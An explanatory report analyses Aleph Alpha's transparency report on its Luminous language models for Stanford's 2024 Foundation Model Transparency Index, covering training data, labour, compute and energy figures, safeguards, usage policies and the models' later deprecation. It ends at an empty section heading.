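# Aleph Alpha's Transparency Report on Luminous for the May 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index

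## Before February 2024: Luminous and the first transparency index

In its public transparency report on Luminous, the German company Aleph Alpha answers 100 questions about the language model. A Stanford-led team of researchers wrote the questions, scored the answers and published the result in May 2024, in the second edition of their Foundation Model Transparency Index (the index). Each question was worth one point, and Luminous earned 75. This tied Aleph Alpha with the Israeli company AI21 Labs for second place among 14 developers, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024). The average was 58, and StarCoder, a model for writing computer code, came first with 85.

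### Aleph Alpha and its models

Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019. The company sells to businesses and public authorities, not the general public, and Fortune (2024) describes its pitch as built on "European values" such as transparency, autonomy and compliance with regulation. One customer was its home city. Aleph Alpha's press release *Luminous* (2023) describes Lumi, a chat assistant for Heidelberg that dates from October 2022. Lumi answers residents' questions from the city's own data and gives a source for each answer. In November 2023 Aleph Alpha announced a funding round of about half a billion dollars, though the German trade press later calculated that only about €110 million of it was equity.

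Luminous came out in April 2022. Like other language models, it was trained on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and it generates text by repeating that prediction. It came in three sizes, measured by the number of parameters, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts. Base had about 13 billion, Extended about 30 billion and Supreme about 70 billion. All three handle English, German, French, Italian and Spanish. Fortune describes Luminous as able to generate images as well as text, but the Stanford team's table of models lists text and images as input and only text as output.

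Aleph Alpha later added control models, versions of Luminous trained further (fine-tuned) to follow instructions and to respond harmlessly to some problematic prompts. The plain models work best when the prompt includes a few worked examples. A control model needs only a single instruction, an approach Aleph Alpha presented as more efficient and more robust.

Customers could send text to Luminous through an API, which connected their software to the model hosted by Aleph Alpha, or have the model installed on their own premises. Some customers therefore held the model's weights, or trained parameters. Bommasani and colleagues classed Aleph Alpha as a "closed" developer because the general public did not have the weights. The staff of the European Open Source AI Index, a separate project that assesses how open AI models are, considered adding Luminous to their list because Aleph Alpha had professed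 a commitment to open source. They found plenty of documentation on the company's website but could not find the model.

The most substantial public evidence of how well Luminous worked was a performance report from February 2023. Aleph Alpha ran Supreme through 16 standard tests of question answering, common-sense reasoning, inference and reading comprehension. Most of the tests offer a set of possible answers and check whether the model gives the correct one the highest probability. The report compared Supreme with OpenAI's GPT-3, Meta's OPT and BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, all with about 175 billion parameters. Aleph Alpha ran the GPT-3 tests itself and took the figures for the other two models from BigScience. It described Supreme's average accuracy as competitive, "especially given our smaller architecture". On a wider set of 28 tests, Aleph Alpha's larger models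 did better than its smaller ones.

Aleph Alpha went further in its press release, putting Luminous on par with the world's leading language models and crediting it with twice their efficiency. The efficiency claim is based on parameter count, 70 billion for Luminous Supreme against 175 billion for GPT-3. "World's leading" is also overstated, since GPT-3 dated from 2020 and the comparison left out ChatGPT, which the release mentions. OpenAI released GPT-4 a month later. Aleph Alpha also promised a 300-billion-parameter model, Luminous-World, for later in 2023, but a year on the company still presented Supreme as its flagship.

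The performance report also covers the models' architecture and the rough amount of training text, but not who prepared the data, what hardware the company used or what harm the models might do. Aleph Alpha also had a model card, which is a developer's public description of a model, its training, its limits and its intended uses. The company later revised the card heavily while the Stanford team was scoring it.

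### The index of October 2023

The index covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build their products on. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) runs it and also maintains HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a public suite of tests. Stanford HAI announced the first edition on 18 October 2023 in *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

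*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) begins its case for an index with social media companies, which disclosed little about how they moderated content and shared user data. The damage came to light late. AI developers seemed to be following the same pattern. OpenAI, for instance, had openly declined to disclose GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute or data. The researchers used a method from social science, where indexes such as the United Nations' Human Development Index break a vague concept into many small measurable parts and add them up. They divided transparency into 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, grouped into three domains.

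| Domain | Indicators | What the questions cover |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 32 | Training data and its copyright status; the people who prepare data, their location and wages; computing power, energy and emissions; training methods |
| Model | 33 | Size and architecture; outside access; capabilities and limitations; risks, safeguards and tests of both |
| Downstream | 35 | Release decisions; licences, usage rules and their enforcement; protection of user data; who uses the model, where, and how they can seek redress |

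The index awards points for disclosure rather than good conduct. A company can get the wage point by publishing what it pays its data workers, even if it pays them badly, while a company that pays well without publishing the wage does not get the point. All indicators have equal weight, so stating what kind of output a model produces counts as much as stating the copyright status of its training data.

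Developers earned points only for information they stated explicitly. If a developer didn't say that it owned the computers it trained on because it considered this obvious, it lost the point for naming the hardware's owner. But the researchers usually rounded up when an answer seemed to deserve half a point, and they acknowledged that some scores may be higher than the documentation warrants.

For the first edition, the team picked ten companies, chose a flagship model for each and searched the web for information, using only what was public on 15 September 2023. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 85.2% of the time. The companies then had two weeks to object. Eight did, contesting between eight and nine scores each on average, and they gained an average of 1.25 points.

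The ten companies averaged 37 points. Meta scored highest, with 54 for Llama 2, and Amazon lowest, with 12. Companies did worst on upstream questions, earning 22.5% of the available points, compared with 42.7% in the model domain and 44.9% downstream. Three companies earned no upstream points. Much of this followed from how a company released its model. Developers that let anyone download the weights earned 53% of the upstream points, while closed developers earned 9%.

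The ten companies did not include Aleph Alpha or any other company headquartered in the European Union. But Aleph Alpha was a closed developer, and closed developers had the weakest upstream record, so its later score is more surprising than it looks from the ranking alone.

### What changed for May 2024

The second edition, also called v1.1, kept the same 100 indicators and the same threshold for each point. Instead of searching the web for answers, the researchers asked each developer to write a transparency report with its own answer to every indicator. Web searches take a great deal of work, can miss information, and often leave the searcher unsure whether a passage in a manual answers the question. A company that writes its own report can also include facts it has never published. Information that was not public when the May 2024 edition began is labeled "new disclosure".

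The team wrote to the leadership of 19 companies in December 2023 and January 2024, and 14 agreed to take part. The other five were 01.AI, Databricks, xAI, Cohere and Inflection. Cohere and Inflection had both been in the first edition, Cohere near the average and Inflection well below it, so the rise in the average from 37 to 58 is affected by which companies were included. The average gain of 19 points among the eight developers in both editions is a better guide. Part of that gain must still come from the new method, because a company answering a questionnaire has a strong incentive to find evidence of its own transparency.

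Some companies told Bommasani and colleagues that they volunteered because customers had asked how transparent their products were. The researchers do not name these companies, but Aleph Alpha, a supplier to German public authorities, would fit the description.

In February 2024 each developer named its flagship model and submitted its report. Aleph Alpha chose Luminous Supreme. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2024) lists it simply as "Luminous" among the published reports. The researchers had advised companies to choose by "greatest resource expenditure, most advanced capabilities, and greatest societal impact", but they could not check the choice, so a developer could have submitted whichever model it had documented best. There is little sign that Aleph Alpha did this, since Supreme was the largest model in the Luminous family.

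That same month, in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) proposed a standard form for such documents, based on social media companies' transparency reports. They later described the May 2024 reports as rudimentary versions of it.

Two researchers spent March scoring the 14 developers on 100 indicators each. As in the first edition, they worked separately, and they agreed on 85.3% of the 1,400 decisions. They discussed the other 206 until they agreed on a score for each. The team had hoped that direct answers from developers would make scoring less subjective, but the agreement rate was almost the same as the first edition's 85.2%. This is weak evidence, because six of the 14 developers and 11 of the 14 models were new to the index. Still, it suggests that much of the difficulty lay in deciding what counts as enough of an answer, which remains difficult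 even when companies write the answers themselves.

In April the researchers sent the scored reports back, and the companies argued. The process was much looser than the two-week window of 2023. It ran over several weeks of emails and video calls, and a company that had missed a point could supply more information and try again. Four people from Aleph Alpha, including both founders, dealt with the Stanford team during the project. Each final report is therefore partly a reply to its graders. Bommasani and colleagues were open about this, and it is hard to call it a flaw, since the aim was to make more information public. But a score from May 2024 reflects how willing a company was to keep answering, as well as what it had published beforehand.

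Some companies that sell mainly to other businesses complained that the yes-or-no scale did not allow certain indicators to be marked "not applicable". Such companies tend to give information directly to their customers under contract. Bommasani and colleagues name Aleph Alpha as an example of a business-to-business developer but do not identify which companies made the request.

Each company then checked its report and approved its release. The reports and scores went online on 21 May 2024, the same day SiliconANGLE published *Stanford HAI says generative AI model transparency is improving* (2024).

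### How to read an entry

All 100 entries in the Luminous report have the same layout. The entry on data access is a good example because Aleph Alpha gave a real answer and received no credit.

The entry opens with the question, here whether people outside the company can access the data used to build the model. The disclosure follows and gives the company's answer. Aleph Alpha wrote that German copyright law requires it to delete training data after use, so it cannot share the data with anyone. A scoring note explains what an answer needs to earn the point. The references are the documents that support the answer, such as a model card or technical documentation.

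The justification field gives the scorers' reasons. It is most useful where a company has written something informative that still doesn't earn the point, which the first edition had no way of showing. This happened with data access, which has two indicators and so 28 possible points across the 14 developers. The researchers awarded only two of those points, both to StarCoder. Companies did not earn points by giving a legal reason for refusing access.

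The last field, new disclosure, records whether the information was already public when the edition began. It matters more for Aleph Alpha than for most other developers, because roughly half of its 75 points came from information it had not made public before.

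## February to April 2024: what Aleph Alpha disclosed about data, labour and compute

Aleph Alpha told the Stanford team far more about how it trained Luminous than about the training data. The index has 26 questions on training data, outside access to that data, the people who work on it and the computing power used in training. Aleph Alpha earned 16 of the 26 points, including every point for compute and none for data access. The averages below come from Bommasani and colleagues.

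| Group of questions | Luminous | Average of the 14 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 4 of 10 | 34% |
| Data access | 0 of 2 | 7% |
| Labour | 5 of 7 | 50% |
| Compute | 7 of 7 | 51% |

### Training data

The company put its training corpus at 3.9 terabytes, or 1 trillion tokens. These figures are consistent, since a token is usually a few letters long and they imply about four bytes per token. Aleph Alpha trained Luminous Supreme on only a little more than half that many tokens. The company's model card gives about 560 billion, and its February 2023 performance report gives about 588 billion. The index asked only for the size of the data, to one significant figure, so the corpus total was enough to earn the point. An estimate of the compute used to train Supreme has to use the smaller token count.

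Aleph Alpha earned three more points for disclosing how it processed the text. It used quality classifiers, which score documents so that the developer can drop the poor ones. It added no synthetic data (text generated by a machine) and did not filter out harmful content. The index gives credit for stating that a step did not happen, so two of Aleph Alpha's four points for data are for steps it didn't take. IBM earned the same point on filtering, although it did filter its data for hate, abuse and profanity, according to Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), the transparency report on IBM's Granite model from the same edition. The lack of a filter also matters for the risks of using Luminous.

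Aleph Alpha scored no points on the other six data questions. Its entry was only "Not disclosed" for the four on sources, copyright status, licences and personal information.

Aleph Alpha left this answer blank, although the model card has a table of six source types. Web crawls make up 71% of the data and books 20%, which leaves about 9% for the other four. The table may be newer than the transparency report, since this copy of the card dates from November 2024. Either way, the researchers scored a blank answer as zero and did not check the model card for an answer.

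The table would probably not have earned the sources point anyway. The scorers wanted a meaningful breakdown, such as named websites, databases or data providers, and ruled out answers like "sourced from the Internet", which is close to "web crawls". IBM got the point by naming 20 sources, including Free Law and StackExchange.

The practical reason for the strictness is that a novelist who reads the table can't tell whether her book is in the corpus. If the shares in the table are counted in tokens, 20% of the corpus is 200 billion tokens, or roughly two million books. The European Union later addressed the same concern in its *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content*, which covers general-purpose AI models and is meant to help copyright holders, among others, enforce their rights. It suggests listing "the main data collections or sets that went into training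 the model" and explaining the remaining sources in prose. To protect trade secrets, it asks for less technical detail than a researcher might want, but a bare entry for "books" would still fall short of it.

Of the points Aleph Alpha missed, the one for disclosing personal information in the data was probably the easiest to get. The scorers would give it to any developer that reported having such information, regardless of how the developer handled privacy. A corpus of mostly web crawls almost certainly contains names and contact details, so one sentence admitting this would probably have been enough. For copyright and licences, the scorers wanted the data broken down in some meaningful way, with the legal status of each part. A table of source types could have been a starting point.

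Few other developers did better here. Only StarCoder's developers earned the points for copyright, licences or personal information, and IBM missed all three despite its list of sources. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the index paper, reports that some developers cited legal exposure as a reason not to disclose information about their data. These companies generally had the information but did not want to publish it. In other cases, the company had never collected the information, and doing so would have been expensive. Either reason could explain Aleph Alpha's blank entries.

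Asked who had created the data, Aleph Alpha answered that they were an "unbiased demographic distribution". The scorers rejected this because it didn't describe the people, for example by where they live, their first language or their occupation. The claim is also hard to believe, because people who write web pages and books are not a random sample of any population. AI21 Labs gave roughly the opposite answer, that most people online come from industrialised countries and tend to be wealthier, younger and male. That answer scored zero too, but it is more informative and probably closer to the truth for Luminous.

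The zero for source selection is harder to explain. Developers were asked how they decided what to include and what to leave out. Aleph Alpha gave a written answer, and the scorers accepted incomplete answers. IBM got the point for a fairly general statement. It said it had drawn on academic, internet, legal and financial text, and had built its own collection because the popular ready-made ones had little on business subjects and critics had found toxic or pirated material in them. IBM's reason for leaving something out may explain the different scores, though the distinction is a fine one.

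The index paper contains a mistake about these scores. Its text names Aleph Alpha as one of only three developers with six or more of the ten data points, but its chart gives Luminous 40%, which matches the four points in the transparency report. The three models at 60% or above in the chart are StarCoder, Granite and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2, so Bommasani and colleagues most likely wrote "Aleph Alpha" where they meant "AI21 Labs". The peer-reviewed version still contains the mistake, which makes Luminous look like one of the best-documented models on data when it was only slightly above average.

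### Data access and German copyright law

Aleph Alpha said it refused access to its data because German copyright law required it to delete training data. The researchers singled this out as the most notable reason of its kind.

Section 44b of the act does contain a rule like this. It allows people to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (automated analysis of large amounts of material), unless the rights holder has reserved that use, and requires them to delete the copies once they no longer need them for the mining. But this rule is narrower than what Aleph Alpha told the Stanford team, as is the wording in the company's own model card. The duty to delete applies only to copies made under this exception, not to text licensed on other terms, books whose copyright has expired, or statutes and court decisions, which German law leaves free of copyright. It also doesn't set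 a deadline at the end of a training run, so a company with three models and a larger one in preparation could argue that it still needed its copies.

Aleph Alpha's answer also states a duty to delete the data. It leaves open whether the company had actually done so by February 2024.

Aleph Alpha might have scored better with a narrower argument for withholding its data. The scorers were willing to accept reasons for withholding specific parts of a dataset if outsiders had some reasonable way to query or obtain the rest, but Aleph Alpha applied its reason to all of the data. Stating that it gave no access did not help either, although a similar statement that it did no filtering had earned it the filtering point. That point requires only a description of what the developer does, even if it does nothing, while the access points require that outsiders can get the data.

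The copyright argument is a reasonable explanation for withholding the text itself, and it is more than most developers offered. IBM, for example, left both access questions blank. But the copyright argument is a much weaker explanation for the missing list of sources, because a company can delete a document and still keep a record of where it came from.

### Labour

In response to the index's labour questions, Aleph Alpha stated that it directly employed everyone who collected, labelled, cleaned or checked data, and that they all worked in Germany under the protection of German labour law. None of this was public before the index's second edition. Aleph Alpha's approach differed from that of developers who use contractors abroad, a practice that has drawn criticism over low pay and exposure to disturbing material.

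The company missed two of the seven points, one of them for wages. Employees in Germany are generally entitled to the national minimum wage, so the workers' location indicates the least they could be paid, but this was not enough to earn the point. Several developers assured Bommasani and colleagues that they paid more than the local minimum, which the researchers also found insufficient. Among developers that used outside data workers, only Stability AI disclosed what it paid.

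Aleph Alpha's five points out of seven for labour was a good result. Four developers scored higher, all with full marks, but the comparison with three of them is a little unfair. Microsoft, Mistral and the group behind StarCoder reported that they used no outside data workers, and the index often awards a point for that answer, including the point for labour protections. The average for labour was 50% across all 14 developers, but 36% without these three. Aleph Alpha reported that it had data workers and described their situation, so it could lose points on more questions.

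Aleph Alpha said it too used only its own staff, but the researchers did not put it in the same group. They may have distinguished between having employees do data work and having no data workers at all, though their description of the group does not make this clear.

### Compute

Luminous was one of three models with full marks for compute, along with StarCoder and Granite. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini each got one point out of seven. Aleph Alpha reported that it had trained Supreme for 12 weeks on 512 A100s, which are Nvidia graphics processors for data centres. It reported a total of 2.98E+23 FLOP, or about 298 billion trillion arithmetic operations, with energy use of 93 megawatt-hours and emissions of 6.45 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

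A reader can check the operations figure in two ways. The first uses a common rule of thumb that training a model of this kind takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. The second multiplies the time the GPUs spent on training by their speed. For Supreme, that means about 839,000 GPU-hours at 167 trillion operations per second.

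| Estimate | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| From the model's size and data | 6 × 70 billion parameters × 560 billion tokens | 2.35E+23 |
| Reported by Aleph Alpha | | 2.98E+23 |
| From the hardware | 839,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 167 trillion | 5.0E+23 |

The highest estimate is a little over twice the lowest, and the reported figure of 2.98E+23 FLOP lies between them. Using the 588 billion tokens from the performance report raises the first estimate to 2.47E+23 FLOP. The rule of thumb also omits some of the computation, so its estimates should be slightly low. These two factors still do not explain the whole difference, since by this rule the reported figure would correspond to about 710 billion tokens. Test runs, or stretches of training that the company had to repeat, could account for the rest.

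The hardware estimate is probably too high. It assumes a rate of 167 trillion operations per second, more than half of an A100's theoretical maximum of 312 trillion, which is good for a long training run. GPUs also spend time waiting, saving progress and restarting after failures. If the reported total is right, the average speed was about 99 trillion operations per second, or a third of the maximum, which is unremarkable for a model from 2022. The GPU-hours look reasonable. Running 512 GPUs continuously for 12 weeks would take about 1.03 million GPU-hours, so 839,000 leaves room for rounding and downtime.

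Mixing up the two token counts would have caused a larger error. Treating the 1 trillion tokens in the data section as the number used for training would give 4.2E+23 FLOP, about 40% above the reported figure.

There is therefore no good reason to doubt the total of 2.98E+23, at least to the one significant figure that the index required. But the point awarded for it is little evidence of accuracy, because the researchers checked whether there was an answer, not whether the numbers added up. IBM earned the same point for answering "240 TFLOPs", which is a speed, not a total. Read as a total, it would be less than a second's work for one A100.

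In February 2025 the European Open Source AI Index published an article questioning whether Luminous had ever been a working language model and suggesting that Aleph Alpha might have built it on another provider's service. The compute figures agree fairly well with the parameter and token counts that Aleph Alpha had published a year before it answered the compute questions, which is some evidence that it trained the model itself. But all these figures come from the company, so they can't settle the question.

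### Energy and emissions

Aleph Alpha's transparency report and model card give different energy figures for Luminous Supreme. The report lists 93 MWh, while the model card lists 266 MWh and assigns the 93 MWh figure to Luminous Extended, the middle model of the family.

The model card's energy figure of 266 MWh is more plausible than the report's 93 MWh, judging by the average power per GPU. Over 839,000 GPU-hours, 266 MWh works out to about 317 watts per GPU, which is plausible for an A100, whose data-centre version can draw up to 400 watts. The report's figure works out to about 111 watts, which is very low for an A100 in the middle of training. Using the full 1.03 million GPU-hours would lower this to about 90 watts.

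Other developers' answers support the same conclusion. IBM reported 153 MWh for Granite, trained on 256 A100s. That is 271 watts per GPU if the energy covers both of the training periods IBM lists, and 566 if it covers only the first. (A figure above 400 can include the rest of the server and the cooling.) Writer, a company that sells language models to businesses, reported 812 MWh for 1,024 A100s running for 74 days, or about 446 watts per GPU. Writer also reported 910,000 GPU-hours, but 1,024 GPUs running for 74 days comes to twice that. The index paper includes this answer without comment too.

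The 93 MWh also fits Luminous Extended quite well. Extended has 30 billion parameters and Supreme has 70 billion. Aleph Alpha trained its smallest model on about 400 billion tokens and its largest on about 588 billion, so Extended was presumably in between. By the rule of thumb, it would then have needed between 29% and 43% as much computing as Supreme, and 93 MWh is 35% of 266 MWh.

Someone at Aleph Alpha most likely copied the wrong line of a table into the transparency report. This is not proven, because the model card is the later document and the company could have measured the energy again or changed its method between the spring of 2024 and November. If the model card is right, Aleph Alpha understated Supreme's energy use by almost two thirds, though its score would have been the same either way.

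The emissions look low whichever energy figure is correct. The 6.45 tonnes of carbon dioxide works out to about 69 grams per kilowatt-hour if the energy used was 93 MWh, and only 24 grams if it was 266 MWh. The same calculation gives 145 grams for IBM and 255 for Writer. Aleph Alpha's emissions look low mainly because it counts electricity used in its own data centre as emission-free, so only computing done elsewhere adds to the total.

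Companies that buy renewable electricity often count this way, and carbon accounting rules allow it. They can also use the average emissions of the local grid, which in Germany were roughly 400 grams per kilowatt-hour at the time. By that method, training Supreme would have caused about 37 tonnes of emissions based on the energy figure in the transparency report, or about 106 tonnes based on the one in the model card. A customer comparing Luminous with another model on emissions would need to know which method each developer used, because the index did not require them to use the same one.

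## February to April 2024: what Aleph Alpha disclosed about risks, safeguards and policies

Aleph Alpha earned every available point for its policies on how customers may use Luminous and what the model should produce. It scored much lower where the Stanford team wanted evidence, such as tests of its safeguards or figures on who uses the model.

| Group of questions | Luminous |
|---|---|
| Risks | 4 of 7 |
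| Safeguards | 1 of 5 |
| Usage policy | 5 of 5 |
| Behaviour policy | 3 of 3 |
| Impact | 2 of 7 |

### Risks

Two of the four risk points were for describing the model's risks and giving examples. Aleph Alpha did both in its model card, which sorts the risks into categories and shows six sample prompts with the model's outputs. The Stanford team wanted developers to cover harm from ordinary use, such as biased answers, as well as malicious uses such as fraud. The six samples can show customers what a bad answer looks like, but not how often to expect one.

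Aleph Alpha disclosed no evaluation of harm from before the release of Luminous, and nothing on intentional harm. Its performance report of February 2023 could not fill the first gap, because it came out ten months after the model and measured accuracy. On tests where the model had to write its own answer, Aleph Alpha counted the answer as correct only if it exactly matched the expected text, so a model could score well and still produce abusive text in other uses.

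It is harder to excuse Aleph Alpha for saying nothing about intentional harm, because a model that writes fluently in five languages is an obvious tool for fraud. The company had also made fewer outside commitments than most of the large American developers. Bommasani and colleagues list which of the 14 developers had joined the White House's voluntary commitments on AI risk in 2023 or helped to found one of two industry groups, the Frontier Model Forum and the AI Alliance. Aleph Alpha and four other developers, including France's Mistral, had done none of these things.

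### What HELM measured

The other two risk points came from HELM, Stanford CRFM's test suite. CRFM is independent of Aleph Alpha, so its tests counted as a third-party evaluation. CRFM also publishes its code and raw results, so outsiders can repeat the tests. Aleph Alpha also received credit through HELM for trustworthiness, which the index scores separately from risk.

However, most of the HELM links in the transparency report lead to HELM Lite, a later edition that measures capabilities. In *HELM Safety* (2024), Stanford CRFM lists HELM Lite among capability tests and contrasts these with safety tests, which it considers largely unstandardised. Readers who follow the links can learn how well Luminous answers questions, but not how often it produces abusive text.

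The original edition, now called HELM Classic, is much more relevant to harm. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) describes its seven measures: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness (whether small changes to a prompt cause errors), fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The researchers applied them to 16 core scenarios where possible, 87.5% of the time. Another 26 scenarios tested more specific abilities and risks, and the first round covered 30 models from 12 organisations, according to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*. Stanford added the three Luminous models later.

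This approach can produce much more evidence than a handful of samples, as one of the toxicity tests shows. In that test, a model continues the beginning of a sentence, which may be toxic or innocuous, and a separate program judges whether the continuation is toxic. Stanford AIMS's *RealToxicityPrompts* presents HELM Classic data from this test for 42 models, with 2,006 prompts and five continuations of each. That comes to about 10,000 outputs per model, compared with six in Aleph Alpha's model card. HELM's scores are not comparable with those published by the test's inventors, who used 25 continuations per prompt and sampled them differently.

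HELM Classic therefore reasonably supports the two risk points, but HELM Lite does not. The credit for trustworthiness is more debatable. HELM Classic covers calibration and robustness, which are plausible parts of trustworthiness, but its developers listed "metrics for trustworthiness" among the things their suite lacked or underrepresented. HELM also could not substitute for the missing pre-release tests, because its first results came out in November 2022, seven months after Luminous.

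Stanford put HELM into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026 and kept the code and raw results online. Anyone who wants to repeat the tests on Luminous also needs access to the model, which Aleph Alpha has since labelled deprecated.

### Safeguards

Aleph Alpha said that it supplied its base models in a "raw state" and that customers should align them (adjust their behaviour to suit the intended use). The company had also not filtered harmful content out of the training data, so customers had a lot to correct.

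The control models were the main help Aleph Alpha offered. *Control AI*, from the German technology news site Heise, compares them to InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions partly by having people rank its answers. Aleph Alpha used an automated process without human feedback. Its chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, promoted the control models mainly for their explainability, which drew on a technique called attention manipulation. This technique identifies which parts of a prompt influenced an answer by changing how much attention the model gives them. An official could use it to check an answer against the source document, but it would not stop the model from writing something hateful.

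Aleph Alpha updated the control models in February 2024, the month it submitted its transparency report. Niklas Finken, one of its engineers, announced the new versions on the company's developer blog. He wrote that they were better at following instructions and "significantly less prone to hallucinations" when the prompt included the right context. In his example, the user asks who commanded the Russian army and supplies a passage about the Battle of Waterloo. The passage names no Russian commander, so the model should reply that the text contains no answer. Finken gave no test scores, and his example is about invented facts, not abuse.

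Aleph Alpha most likely earned its single point for safeguards by describing them. To earn more, a developer had to demonstrate its safeguards, evaluate them, and make it possible for outsiders to check the results. Aleph Alpha provided two sample answers and offered Stanford free access to the model, but the scorers gave no further points for either.

This seems fair, because measuring what a safeguard does requires running the same prompts with and without it, and two answers are far too few for that. Free access would have let Stanford run such a test, but it was no substitute for a result. Other developers also had trouble here, and Bommasani and colleagues name safeguard evaluations as an area with very little progress since the Index's first edition.

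### Who should align the model?

There is a decent business argument for leaving alignment to customers. They build tools for particular jobs, and a safeguard that suits one job can make the model useless for another. For instance, software that sorts complaints about hate speech has to process hateful text, so it can't use a model that rejects such text.

Customers can also limit what a model does within their own software. In March 2023 Aleph Alpha added a setting that restricts Luminous to a list of permitted words. A short list leaves the model little opportunity to produce insulting text. In the company's demonstration, the model had to classify the temperature in a short text as low, medium or high, and the venue as Venice, Munich or Stockholm. It correctly chose "high" and "Munich", whereas without the restriction it produced nothing useful.

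Aleph Alpha kept to this approach with Pharia-1, the successor to Luminous, which it released in two versions. It described one as suitable for critical applications "without the risk of shutdown behavior", which apparently means refusing to answer, and said the other had extra safety guardrails. In June 2026, the company again gave customers more control by making the guardrails in its chat software more configurable, according to *PhariaAI v1.260600.0*.

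Aleph Alpha also let the public use Luminous directly, which weakens the argument. In its playground, a public test site, the model portrayed Muslims and women negatively and produced arguments in favour of Hitler and National Socialism. The fact-checking site Mimikama reported this after the company's big funding round, and noted that the German outlets Zeit, Tagesspiegel and Golem had confirmed it. Aleph Alpha responded that it focused on companies and organisations rather than end users. Its work for organisations includes an assistant that helps officials in the state of Baden-Württemberg search documents and create templates.

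This is a poor defence of the playground, where the public used the model directly rather than through a business customer. If customers were supposed to align the model, Aleph Alpha had to do so for its own site. Mimikama also mentions that the company adjusted its filters, so it could evidently do some of this work.

VIER, which offered the model to its own customers, warned in *Luminous Supreme Control* that even the control version needed fine-tuning before use in a chat application, because it might otherwise give discriminatory or biased answers. A small town hall may struggle with this fine-tuning, though a large company can probably manage it.

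Leaving alignment to customers is defensible for narrow tools, especially if the customer has technical staff, but it does not justify the lack of testing. Customers who have to fix a model need to know what is wrong with it, and Aleph Alpha was in the best position to find out.

### Release and rules of use

Aleph Alpha described four steps for releasing a model. A research committee considers it, an ethics review follows, partners get access, and then the company puts it on its API. The order is sensible because problems can emerge while only a few organisations have the model. But Aleph Alpha disclosed no tests for harm, so it is hard to tell what evidence the ethics reviewers had.

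The five points for usage policy cover who may use the model, what they may use it for, how Aleph Alpha enforces the rules, whether it explains its enforcement decisions and how users can appeal. The three points for behaviour policy cover which outputs the company allows, how it enforces those limits and how the limits fit with the rules for users. The policy points only require a developer to explain its rules, so Aleph Alpha could get full marks for behaviour policy while scoring one out of five for safeguards.

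Enforcement is difficult because Aleph Alpha does not inspect the requests customers send to its API. This is good for privacy, and a public authority handling residents' data would have reason to insist on it, but the company therefore depends largely on other people to notice misuse. The public can report violations, there is a whistleblowing channel, and users can appeal through a dedicated contact address.

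Aleph Alpha kept the same arrangement for its next model. The model card *Pharia-1-LLM-7B-control* lists possible penalties, which include removing published content, claiming compensation, closing an account and taking away credits. Aleph Alpha offers the appeals procedure for reports that are not anonymous, and also gives customers and partners a ticketing system.

Such a system can catch a customer who openly publishes abusive text under its own name. It is much weaker against fraud, because the victim of a fraudulent email cannot know which model wrote it. Closing an account also does little to stop a customer who runs Luminous on its own servers. In that case Aleph Alpha would have to rely on its contract and, if necessary, the courts.

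### Missing figures on impact

Aleph Alpha refused to give figures on the applications built on Luminous, the sectors that use it or the number of people it affects. It earned two of the seven impact points. Developers across the industry disclose little about impact. The ten companies in the first edition earned only 11% of the impact points, and in May 2024 Bommasani and colleagues still listed downstream impact among the areas where most or all developers were opaque.

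Some of these figures would have been hard for Aleph Alpha to produce because it does not read API requests and may see even less of what customers do on their own premises. A city that runs a chat assistant, for example, could more easily count the residents who use it.

Aleph Alpha knows who its customers are, so it could have counted them by sector without reading their requests. Confidential contracts might prevent it from naming some customers, but they are a weaker reason for withholding totals. Some of its public-sector work was already public, including the assistants for Heidelberg and Baden-Württemberg.

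### The withdrawal of Luminous

Aleph Alpha also earned a point for promising not to deprecate old versions of its models. Deprecating software means advising customers to stop using it, usually because the supplier plans to remove it later. The promise matters to a business that has tested its product with one version of a model, because a newer version may answer differently even if it is better overall.

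At the time, Aleph Alpha kept old versions of its models available. When it updated the control models in February 2024, it left the default names pointing to the old versions until 4 March. After that, customers got the new models automatically but could still choose the May 2023 versions by using names that included the version's date.

In late August 2024, about three months after Stanford published the promise, Aleph Alpha launched PhariaAI, a software package for running AI models from various suppliers. In the announcement, the company referred to "its former Luminous model family". By November, the Luminous model card was in a documentation folder named "Deprecated Luminous". Fortune reported that language models were no longer the centrepiece of the company's commercial strategy. "Just having an European LLM is not sufficient as a business model," Andrulis told Bloomberg in an interview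 that the European Open Source AI Index quotes.

Aleph Alpha does not appear to have announced a shutdown date, a notice period or terms for customers who still used Luminous. It may have settled these privately, as suppliers to businesses often do. *PhariaAI HOME*, the start page of its later documentation, presents Pharia-1-LLM-7B as the company's own language model. That model has 7 billion parameters, a tenth as many as Luminous Supreme.

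A customer who read the promise in May 2024 would hardly have expected Aleph Alpha to deprecate the whole Luminous family within six months. The promise could, however, be read more narrowly, as a commitment to keep older versions available only as long as the company still sold Luminous.

Customers who had installed Luminous on their own premises were in a better position because they held the weights, but they still needed software to run them. Aleph Alpha's program for this is called the luminous worker, although it also runs other models. The company was still making it faster in October 2024, according to the updates listed in *Announcing support for numerous additional open-source models through vLLM-based worker*.

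In June 2026 Aleph Alpha also deprecated the luminous worker. The release notes do not mention the Luminous models, and deprecated software often keeps working for some time. But the worker depends on the API scheduler, the program that passes it requests, and in 2024 Aleph Alpha guaranteed compatibility only between versions of the two released within two weeks of each other. If that rule still applies once updates to the worker stop, a customer who wants to keep the worker will soon have to stop updating the scheduler too, and go without its security fixes.

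## May 2024 to December 2026: where the 75 points came from and what followed

### The score by domain

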